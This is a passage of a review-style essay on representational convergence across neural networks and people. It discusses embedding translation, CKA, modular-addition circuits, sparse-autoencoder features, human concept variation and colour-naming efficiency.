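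- Reconstruction: an embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model's space should come out nearly unchanged.
- Cycle consistency: translating an embedding into the other model's space and back again should also return the original.
- Preservation of similarities: translation should not alter how similar the embeddings are to one another.

The first three requirements still allow systematic mistakes. If the translator swapped all the recipes with all the football reports, the discriminators could still classify the results as real, and translating back could reverse the swap and restore the originals. Requiring the translator to preserve similarities makes such a swap harder, because recipes and football reports differ in how similar they are to other texts. When Jha and colleagues removed either this requirement or cycle consistency, the share of correct translations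 for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero.

The main experiments used five text models and tested all 20 directions of translation between them. Three of the models were built on BERT. Embeddings from those three matched almost perfectly without any translation, so only the other 14 directions are a real test. A translation counted as correct if the nearest of the second model's embeddings was the one for the same text:

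| Texts | Candidates | Correct, lowest to highest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Same collection, to or from the text side of CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

With 8,192 candidates, guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time, so the results in the first row are very strong evidence of a shared shape. The results for tweets show that the translation also works on a kind of text not used in training. The poor results for medical records may be partly because the records are so alike, since even some of the BERT-based models matched less well on them. CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions, was much harder to translate, and with two of the five text models the method failed almost completely.

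Training was also unreliable. In a separate check with unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs with different random starting values reached 80% accuracy. Jha and colleagues based their main results on the best of several runs. The 12 failures can't mean that the models have different shapes, because the method succeeded on the same models three times.

Someone who steals a database of embeddings could use the method to translate them into the space of a familiar model and then reconstruct parts of the original texts. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues recovered some information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails.

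### A rotation is nearly enough

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) achieved similar results without adversarial training. The method sorts each model's embeddings into about 20 clusters, then tries to match the two models' clusters so that their tables of similarities agree as closely as possible. It repeats the matching 30 times because any single attempt may fail. The matched cluster centres serve as anchors, which give every text a relative representation.

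The method then pairs each text from the first model with the average of the 50 most similar texts from the second. These rough pairs are good enough to fit a rotation. Applying the rotation gives better pairs, which give a better rotation, and the process repeats, as with the corrections to the air thermometer.

The translations were correct for 96 to 100% of 8,192 texts in all 20 directions. Dar needed only 60,000 sentences, including those for testing, and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. The final map is an average of rotations, so it can do little except turn the whole arrangement. The models' arrangements must therefore already have had roughly the same shape.

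The match is still far from exact. After centring, the average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and its target ranged from 0.49 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. That is enough to pick the right text out of thousands, because two random directions in these 768-dimensional spaces would almost never have a cosine similarity above 0.15.

These successes are also limited to similar models, all of which turn text into embeddings for much the same purposes. Jha and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to networks with the same training objective and the same type of data.

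### Matching pictures to words

Pictures and words are a harder case. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match image categories to their names using only the distances within each model. For each category, such as "cat" or "ship", they averaged an image model's representations of many pictures and a language model's representations of several phrases. They then looked for the matching π that minimises

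Σ (d(i, j) in images − d(π(i), π(j)) in text)²

where d is the distance between two categories and the sum covers every pair. With ten categories there are 3,628,800 possible matchings, few enough for an exact search.

Most image models beat the 10% expected from guessing. With DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions, the best matching was 80% correct on one collection of pictures and 100% on another with the same ten categories, each with a different language model. The researchers also had a computer sort unlabelled pictures into ten clusters and match the clusters to words. This labelled up to 51% of the pictures correctly.

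The results depended heavily on the search method. On one ten-category problem, two standard approximate methods got 34% and 38% of the categories right, while the methods that found the true minimum got all of them right. A researcher who used only the approximate methods might have concluded that the image model and the language model were barely alike.

The time needed for matching grows with the fifth power of the number of categories, so matching twice as many takes about 32 times as long. The larger tests are also harder to interpret, because Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairing to choose categories whose distances in pictures and words already agreed best. Matching was often accurate with fewer than 40 of these categories but got worse with more. This shows that some sets of categories have nearly the same arrangement in pictures and words, but not that a typical set does.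 Koepke and colleagues, who found little agreement between images and captions on fine details, object that blind matching has worked only in restricted settings like these.

### One rotation for pictures and text

In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) studied models such as CLIP, which each have one network for pictures and another for text. They showed the same pictures to two of these models and fitted a rotation Q (which could include a reflection) that mapped the first model's picture representations onto the second's. The same Q also aligned the two models' text representations, although they had used no text to fit it.

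This was not a foregone conclusion, because models of this type keep pictures and text in separate regions of the space. A rotation that fits the pictures could have done anything to the text. The explanation is that training depends only on the inner products between pictures and texts. If f and g are the picture and text networks of one model, and f′ and g′ are those of the other, Gupta and colleagues prove that when

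f(x) · g(y) = f′(x) · g′(y)

for a small but varied set of pictures x and texts y, the two models must be related by a single rotation that applies to both pictures and text. Stretching is impossible because every representation has length 1.

They also explain why models trained on different data might have the same inner products. If each training set is a filtered sample of the same underlying world, and the filtering of pictures is unrelated to the filtering of text, then the ideal inner products differ only by a constant. In real data, the two kinds of filtering may be related. Each model also learned from pictures paired with captions, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained only on pictures would agree with one trained only on text.

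### Similar representations and similar reasoning

Two models may represent a problem in similar ways and then do different things with it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, examined this in 16 language models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They gave the models 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded each model's activity at the last word or symbol of the question. They then compared the models by CKA. Most of the results cover the 14 smaller models:

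| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |

The first two rows fit poorly with the idea that models converge because they represent the world accurately, since agreement was higher on the problems that most of them got wrong. But the pattern reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has only a few correct methods, which would force successful models to work alike. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

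The "decision" is the first layer at which a simple classifier can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. The fall in CKA after that layer fits the view that models read a question in similar ways but reason about it differently. But a language model's last layers prepare its next word, and these models have different vocabularies, so their activity might diverge there even if their reasoning were the same.

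Usama and Chang also tested whether models share information about their own correctness. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's activity whether that model would be right, and applied it to another model. It was 66% accurate there, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the relevant directions from a model's activity changed only 1.5% of its answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. They conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it. However, this is weak evidence about how models reason, because the classifier barely beat guessing and so found very little shared information.

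Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Trained models have an average CKA of 0.612 in one comparison, but at least 0.83 on both hard and easy problems. Deep layers score 0.917 in one place, but the layers after the decision score 0.274. Different choices of layers might explain this, but until someone clarifies it, the exact sizes of these gaps deserve little weight.

Smith and colleagues provide firmer evidence that different representations can serve the same function, because they knew what information each sender had. Their coloured patches worked in a digit classifier without representing digits. Usama and Chang's results suggest that similar representations can also lead to different answers. Average CKA was higher when two models gave different answers to a problem (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906).

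### Why untrained networks agree

The most surprising result in the table is that untrained models, whose parameters still have their random starting values, were more alike than trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.59 against 0.44), so the result is not just a quirk of CKA.

Untrained networks can agree because they preserve some of the structure of their inputs. Schnaus and colleagues found that an untrained image network roughly preserves the distances between pictures. Both this network and the raw pixels agreed somewhat with a language model about which pictures were alike, though less than trained networks did. This is probably because pictures of related things often have similar colours, such as the green landscapes behind many animals. Untrained language models could similarly agree on which questions have similar lengths or contain the same words.

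The control shows that untrained networks can reach a CKA of 0.86, so a high score between trained models, such as 0.8, is not by itself evidence that they learned the same thing. Usama and Chang infer that learning produces the convergence because CKA rises between the input layer and the middle layers, but the untrained models show that networks can score high without learning.

A lower CKA after training does not show that models share fewer abstractions. Suppose two people who can't read sort the same books by size. They will agree almost perfectly. If they learn to read and sort the books by subject, they will probably agree less, because subjects are harder to judge, but their shared way of sorting will be much more like an abstraction. Similarly, a CKA of 0.864 based on length and wording could reflect less shared understanding than a CKA of 0.612 based on meaning.

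CKA can't distinguish these cases because it measures how much two arrangements agree, not why. A better comparison would first remove the part of each trained model's similarities that can be predicted from the questions' length, their wording and an untrained copy of the model. Any remaining agreement between the trained models would be much harder to explain without learning.

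## Tasks with known answers, and the search for matching features

People chose what to photograph and what to write about, so image models and language models may agree only because they picked up the same human habits. More varied data helps only partly, because even satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed to record what interested them. This objection applies to almost every comparison of large models. To answer it, researchers need to know how much of the agreement comes from the data, the architecture, and the training objective (what the model learns to do).

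### What makes image models alike

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 image models on 23 collections of pictures, from pets to medical scans. The models were trained on three kinds of objective. Supervised models learn to sort pictures into categories people chose. Image-text models, such as CLIP, learn to match pictures with captions. Self-supervised models, such as DINOv2, need neither labels nor captions. They may learn to fill in missing parts of a picture or to match two views of the same one.

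When the researchers grouped the models by CKA, the groups followed the training objective much more closely than architecture or size. Image-text models were the most alike, whatever their design. This casts some doubt on the idea that the world alone causes convergence, because the models that agreed most had all learned from human captions.

Ciernik and colleagues then asked whether similarity on one collection predicts similarity on another. For each collection, they listed the CKA scores of all 2,016 pairs of models, and then they correlated the lists. The average correlation was 0.76, so two models that were unusually alike on flowers tended to be unusually alike on other pictures too. Self-supervised models gave the most consistent results and supervised models the least. The researchers suspect that labels and captions tie a model to particular human categories, which fit some collections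 badly.

The study can't fully separate the effects of the training objective from those of the training data, because only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled dataset, was supervised. The size of the training set seemed to matter little, but training on less varied images made a noticeable difference.

Good performance didn't always require similar representations. Many pairs of accurate models had low similarity on the varied photographs of ImageNet, but accurate models were always similar on collections of one kind of thing, such as flowers. A varied collection may offer several ways to succeed, since a model can recognise a boat by its shape or by the water around it.

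### Adding on a clock face

Researchers can avoid human photographs and text by choosing a task from mathematics. They train many networks on it and check whether the networks' internals contain an abstraction that mathematicians already know to be correct. The networks still share their training data, but the data contain only the rules of the task, so there are no human habits for the networks to reproduce.

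The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers normally use a clock with a prime number of hours, such as 59 or 113. Each number reaches the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3. The network trains on some of the possible sums and must work out the others.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small network had solved the task by arranging the numbers in circles and adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm. It gives each number a the position

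(cos(2πka/n), sin(2πka/n))

where n is the number of hours and k, the frequency, sets how far apart successive numbers are. On an ordinary clock, n is 12, k is 1 and each hour takes up 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). The network can add the angles by multiplying these coordinates:

cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

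The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point, so 1 o'clock scores 1, and 12 and 2 o'clock each score 0.87.

That margin is narrow, and with 59 hours it would be much narrower. Networks therefore use several circles with different frequencies. On a second 12-hour circle with k = 5, each hour moves 150 degrees, so the answers 12 and 2 score −0.87. When the network adds the scores from both circles, the right answer gets 2 and no wrong answer gets more than 1.

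### The same method with different parts

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the test from clock arithmetic to other groups. In mathematics, a group is a set of actions that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a polygon or the ways to reshuffle five cards. They proposed that a network combines two actions by converting each into a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplying the matrices, and choosing the action whose matrix matches the product. The clock algorithm is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

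Researchers trained networks on seven mathematical groups, using two architectures and four random starting values for each. All the networks seemed to use the same method. In the network they studied most closely, which combined reshuffles of five cards, two sets of matrices explained 85% of the variation in the output scores. Removing the remaining 15% did not harm performance.

But the networks didn't all learn the same matrices. Among 50 networks that differed only in their starting values, most used two sets, and some used more. One common set recorded only whether a reshuffle was odd or even, while another consisted of four-by-four matrices. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their evidence supported "weak universality", in which networks share general principles, but not "strong universality", in which they share specific features and circuits.

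In modular addition, this means that two networks may use circles with different frequencies. Suppose one uses a 59-hour circle with frequency k = 1 and the other a circle with k = 17. A number's position on either circle identifies it exactly. But the nearest neighbours of 10 are 9 and 11 on the first circle, and 3 and 17 on the second. A test of neighbour overlap would find no agreement here, although both networks use the same method and hold the same information.

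Researchers disagree about the shared method, even though they can read every number in these small networks. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined networks trained to combine reshuffles of five or six objects and found a different algorithm. In their account, neurons sort the reshuffles into classes called cosets. For example, sorting the 120 reshuffles of five cards by which card ends up on top gives five classes of 24. Combining enough different sortings identifies a single reshuffle. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, point out that this pattern guarantees correct answers only under some further conditions, which Stander and colleagues did not explicitly check.

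### Clock or pizza?

Zhong and colleagues found a second way to add on a circle. Their pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, that point is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15 degrees. For 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, the halfway point is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195 degrees. Both points are on the same line through the centre, as are the halfway points of all other pairs that add up to 1. The network only needs to identify which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, the point belongs to.

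The resulting score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is 2πk/n. The clock algorithm has only the second factor. The first factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, and it is zero when a and b are directly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both give the exact centre, so one pizza can't tell them apart.

The pizza algorithm struggles with numbers that are nearly opposite on a circle, which gave Zhong and colleagues a way to recognise it. They compared two versions of a transformer, the design behind most language models. The attention mechanism, which controls how much each input counts, could adapt to the input in one version and was fixed in the other. When they left only one circle in place, the fixed version got 33% of sums right and failed on nearly opposite numbers. With three circles, it got 91%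 right. The adaptive version, which seemed to use the clock algorithm, got 100% right with three circles.

When the researchers gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a fairly sharp boundary. The task and the data stayed the same, so the architecture seemed to determine the algorithm.

Neither algorithm appeared in every network. Among transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clear circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The test for circles was strict, so some of the other networks may have used imperfect circles, but at least one arranged the numbers roughly along a line.

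### Are both algorithms instances of one scheme?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms carry out the same plan in two ways. The plan resembles using the Chinese Remainder Theorem to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either 3 or 4, and 1 o'clock is the only hour on a 12-hour clock with both remainders.

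A 59-hour clock can't be divided evenly into remainder classes, because 59 is prime. But a neuron with frequency 17 that responds most strongly to 10 also responds to 3 and 17, and a little less to 24 and 55. These numbers are seven apart around the clock and form an approximate remainder class, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and several together leave only one candidate.

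Almost any successful method might seem to fit a scheme this general, so the theory's more specific predictions matter most. It predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n, and the measured numbers followed that curve closely. On a 66-hour clock, where exact remainder classes exist, networks tended to use the frequencies that match them. The researchers could replace the neurons of some networks with simple sine waves without losing any accuracy. Their experiments covered only modular addition, and they rely on Stander's results to claim that the scheme extends to reshuffles.

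Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that clock networks do not really use the clock algorithm. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and plotted each group's activity for every pair of inputs. Both kinds of network, including a supposed clock that Zhong and colleagues had published, produced the same filled disc rather than the circle expected from the clock algorithm. Across hundreds of trained networks, the statistics of the two designs were almost indistinguishable.

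A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side, produced a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A torus keeps the two positions separate, and flattening it in a particular way gives the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks learn either a common shape or a flattened version of it. This restores some universality, but flattening loses information. A common first layer also doesn't guarantee the same later steps. In the two networks that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, the pizza network's output scores depended much more on the gap between the two numbers than the other network's did.

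More recent work supports the idea that each neuron uses a single frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes a network of 1,024 neurons that does addition modulo 3 and modulo 5 at the same time. Each neuron settled on a single combination of frequencies.

These experiments are fairly strong evidence against the shared-training-data objection, since networks often form circles when trained on data that contain no human habits. However, modular addition has an exact and very regular structure, which concepts like "tree" and "debt" lack. Even with that structure, the networks varied in their frequencies and perhaps in their algorithms, so we should expect at least as much variation where the task allows more solutions.

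### Models that predict the results of actions

A world model takes a scene and an action, such as pushing a block, and predicts the resulting scene. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning to make such predictions makes different models' representations more similar.

Each of their models combined a ready-made image network, which the researchers left unchanged, with a six-layer predictor. The image network turned pictures into representations, and the predictor learned how actions change those representations. The image networks included DINOv2, MAE (trained to fill in missing parts of pictures), SigLIP (trained to match pictures with text) and ResNet, an older design that isn't a transformer. The models learned five simulated tasks, including finding a way through a maze and moving a rope.

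Li and colleagues measured the neighbour overlap between each predictor and a reference predictor based on DINOv2. On most tasks, the overlap rose clearly during training for predictors based on MAE and SigLIP but stayed low for those based on ResNet. Overlap was usually lower for the barely trained predictors than for their image networks, then often recovered as training continued. The predictors generally did not become more like their own image networks over this period, so the agreement did not simply come from those networks. Training for much longer did not steadily increase the overlap further.

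The ResNet model's low overlap might mean that architecture limits convergence, but poor performance could explain it equally well. The model was much worse than the others at some tasks, with a success rate of 26% at pushing objects, compared with 68% or more for the others.

The researchers also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training small networks to connect them. These are the success rates on two navigation tasks:

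| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

The original models succeeded on the wall task 90% (DINOv2), 86% (SigLIP) and 56% (MAE) of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the failures in the last two rows mainly to MAE's weakness at this task, but that can't be the whole explanation, because MAE alone succeeded more than half the time. Their summary score is also generous. It divides the stitched success rate by the product of the two original rates, so DINOv2 joined to MAE gets 0.42/(0.90 × 0.56), or 0.83, even though the combination succeeded less often than either original model.

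Training on a common prediction task therefore seems to make some models more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, but it doesn't reliably make their parts interchangeable. The experiment is also a weaker answer to the shared-data objection than arithmetic is, because every predictor learned from the same simulations and relied on a pretrained image network.

### Searching for the same feature in large networks

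Nobody knows in advance which abstractions a large language model should contain, so researchers look for features that recur in several networks. A feature is a direction or unit that responds to one recognisable property of the input.

The earliest searches compared single neurons. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid and colleagues looked for neurons in different image models that responded to the same parts of the same pictures. They found matches even between models that classify pictures and models that generate them. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of a language model, each trained from different random starting values. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons had consistent counterparts in the other versions.

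One reason for the low figure is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A network may still have a clean feature for each of them, spread over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover such features. An autoencoder learns to rewrite a representation x as

x ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction that stands for one feature and each h is the strength of that feature. The list may contain tens of thousands of features, but training forces all except a few strengths to be zero for any given input. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to describe what they have in common.

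Lan and colleagues used autoencoders to compare language models. They paired features that were active on the same text and tested whether the two sets of features were arranged similarly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as showing that the spaces the features span are similar even across different language models. This is evidence of shared structure, but it doesn't mean that every feature in one model has a counterpart in the other.

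### Does the model vary, or the instrument?

In a simpler comparison, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoders' random starting values. The two learned different features, but they should have learned nearly identical ones if an autoencoder simply revealed the model's features.

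They paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity. A pair counted as shared if the directions for detecting the feature and the directions for rebuilding the representation both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and if both kinds of direction led to the same pairing. In Pythia 160M, a small model, 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

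Shared features were easier to describe on average, but each autoencoder lacked some meaningful features that the other had learned. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to short pieces of longer words.

When autoencoders trained on the same model find different features, the variation must come from the autoencoders. They lack comparability in Regnault's sense because, like mercury thermometers made of different glass, they disagree when measuring the same thing. This affects any comparison between models. If two autoencoders trained on the same model match on only 30% of their features, then two language models that match on 25% may be almost as alike as this method can show.

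The design of the autoencoder also matters. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used an older kind of autoencoder with fewer features, had found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the older kind is more stable, and that the overlap increases with longer training and decreases with more features. Consistent results don't prove that an autoencoder is accurate, though.

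Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders can rebuild a language model's representations well without finding the same features as each other. They used an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the model's activity as a reference and compared it with others trained on smaller samples. With 5 million tokens, the rebuilt representations were nearly as useful to the language model, but only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also proved that more data will eventually make the features agree if there is only one best set of features and certain other conditions hold.

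That last condition may be false. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to rebuilding the representation and fall into small groups of dimensions that do recur. An autoencoder may therefore find the same plane each time but divide it along different axes, much as two observers could describe a spinning gear using different mixtures of its velocity and temperature. This would explain why Lan and colleagues found similar spaces while Paulo and Belrose found different features. It also leaves the strong claim about natural abstractions unsettled, because the model may have no preferred axes within these planes, or it may have them and the autoencoders miss them.

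### Fractured representations and the features nobody reports

Two networks can also differ in how well organised they are. Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some of the networks came from a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and bred new variations from them. The researchers used ordinary gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

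The networks produced practically the same outputs, but their internal structure was very different. In the bred network for the skull, changing one connection could open and close the mouth while leaving the rest of the picture sensible. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a face. Kumar and colleagues call this disorganised structure a fractured, entangled representation, and suspect that large models have it too. Their evidence for this is indirect, because a separate control for the mouth is no use to a network that has to draw only one skull.

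If they are right, a search for matching features would give too favourable an impression of large networks, because it picks out the well-organised parts. Researchers tend to notice features they can name, so a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars is less likely to appear in a list of universal features. The classic examples of universal features in image models are detectors for edges and curves. These are also efficient ways to describe almost any photograph, which may be why many networks learn them. Agreement on edges is therefore weak evidence that networks agree on "dog" or "debt".

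A reported match is therefore much more informative when researchers also state how many features they tried to match. Gurnee's 1 to 5% and Paulo and Belrose's 30% are useful for this reason. Striking matches presented without such a figure could come from networks that share nearly all their features or hardly any.

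## People, brains and networks

The same-kind ceiling for any comparison between people and machines is how far people agree with one another.

### How many concepts of a finch?

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about animals and the other half about politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and 36 pairs from the same category, such as a whale and a penguin. For each pair, they chose which of the two was more like the target. Each pair came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing.

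To count the variants of each concept, the researchers grouped people who answered alike, allowing for the 12% inconsistency. They used a rule called the Chinese restaurant process, which leaves the number of groups open but favours a few large ones. Under this rule, the hundredth person has a 30/100 probability of joining an existing group of 30 and a 1/100 probability of starting a new group. The answers can outweigh this preference if people clearly differ.

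With up to a hundred people per animal, the method found 5 to 13 groups. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14% to 70%, depending on the animal. In a second experiment, a thousand new participants answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a finch is smart, and the method found 6 to 11 groups for the same animals.

A larger sample would reveal rarer variants. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species they have missed, and one of their formulas is

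total ≈ observed + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

where n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If 100 people form eight groups, of which three have one member and one has two, the estimate is 8 + 0.99 × 9/2, or about 12.5. With a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues concluded that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns.

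There are reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. The restaurant rule alone, without any answers, produces an average of about five groups among a hundred people, although the researchers found similar ranges with a different starting assumption. They also report that agreement between two people averaged 50% and fell as low as 33% for one concept. The 33% can't be a plain rate of agreement on questions with two options, because if a share p of people choose the first option, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. Some participants may also have compared shapes while others compared habitats. In that case the questions lacked measurement invariance, and people with the same concept of a finch could have ended up in different groups.

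The answers about features are easier to interpret. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. On most questions, people guessed that about two-thirds of others would give the same answer as them, whatever the true share was. A researcher who set the ceiling by intuition would therefore often set it too high.

### Word meanings across languages

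Speakers of one language learn its words from one another, so comparing languages is a harder test. *From Text to Thought*, a review of language research for psychologists, cites English "funny", which means both humorous and odd, and Russian "ruka", which means both arm and hand. Even direct translations can have different associations. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* mentions the rose, whose name suggests romance in some languages but not in others.

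In 2020, Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages. For each meaning, they took its nearest neighbours in a representation learned from text in one language and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were equally near in another language. Words for numbers, quantities and relatives matched best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and manufactured objects matched much less well. Languages matched better if they were close geographically or historically, or if their speakers had similar cultures.

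This result is better evidence that cultures have different associations than that they have different categories. Number words form a tight system, so "three" will almost always be near "four". But the neighbours of "salmon" depend on whether people write about it as food, wildlife or a livelihood, so two cultures could pick out exactly the same fish and still get a low score. Different categories would be more awkward for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since animals and plants seem more likely than family relations to have natural boundaries.

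### Colour names as compression

Colours vary continuously, with no obvious boundaries between categories. The World Color Survey recorded how 110 nonindustrialised societies name colours, according to *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*. Some languages have only a few basic colour words and others have many, yet languages with about the same number often have similar boundaries between colour categories.

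Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues proposed in 2018 that efficient compression explains both the agreement and the variety. On their account, a good set of colour words makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

The first term is complexity, the number of bits that the word W carries about the speaker's mental impression M. The second contains accuracy, the number of bits that the word carries about the actual colour U, which the listener has to infer. β sets the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity.

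Suppose there are four equally common colours: dark red, light red, dark green and light green. Speakers never confuse red with green, but their impression of the shade is right only 60% of the time.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" and "green" | 1 | 1 |
| "Dark" and "light" | 1 | 0.03 |
| A word for each of the four | 2 | 1.03 |

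"Dark" and "light" are as complex as "red" and "green" but give the listener almost no information. Having words for red and green is worthwhile once β, the weight given to accuracy, is above 1, but four words do better than two only when β is above about 34. The theory therefore predicts that vocabularies grow in a particular order, and that languages with the same β will divide colours in similar ways. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the surveyed languages came close to the best accuracy possible for their complexity.

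If they are right, speakers of two languages can follow the same principle and still use different categories. This convergence is weaker than sharing a set of abstractions, but more predictable than chance resemblance.

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game of telling each other which colour they meant. The names the networks developed had a similar balance of accuracy and complexity to those in human languages, but this depended on the networks communicating in separate symbols, as people do with words. The researchers concluded that efficient colour names don't require human biology. However, human biology can still influence such experiments through the data. The agents in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication* received colours in CIELAB coordinates, which colour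 scientists designed so that distances match the differences people see.

It is also unclear how languages become efficient. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute over whether the pressure comes from learners, who may prefer simple systems, or from speakers and listeners trying to understand each other.

### The odd-one-out task

The largest comparisons of people and networks use everyday objects. A participant sees photographs of three objects and chooses the one least like the other two. The objects come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object. The third object affects how similar the other two seem. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato and milk are the most similar pair if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it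 is wine.

There are 1.06 billion possible triplets. More than 12,000 people have judged 4.7 million of them, or 0.44%. To predict the rest, researchers describe each object by a list of numbers, one for each dimension, none of them negative. The similarity s of two objects is the inner product of their lists, and the probability that people choose object k as the odd one out is

P(k) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

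For example, suppose the dimensions are "animal", "furry" and "lives in water". A dog and a wolf are both (1, 1, 0) and a jellyfish is (1, 0, 1). The dog and wolf have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 1 to the jellyfish. The formula gives a 58% chance that people choose the jellyfish and a 21% chance for each of the others.

A computer starts from random numbers and adjusts them to make people's choices as probable as possible, while a penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. The same human judgments give 66 dimensions with one fitting method and 68 with another. The ban on negative numbers also helps to fix the axes, because rotating the lists would usually make some entries negative. Fixed axes allow researchers to compare single dimensions between people and networks, but the method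 builds in the assumption that objects have tidy, separate properties.

People often disagree about the same triplet, so even an ideal method would predict about 67% of individual choices. The 66 dimensions predict 64%.

### Language models and the missing colours

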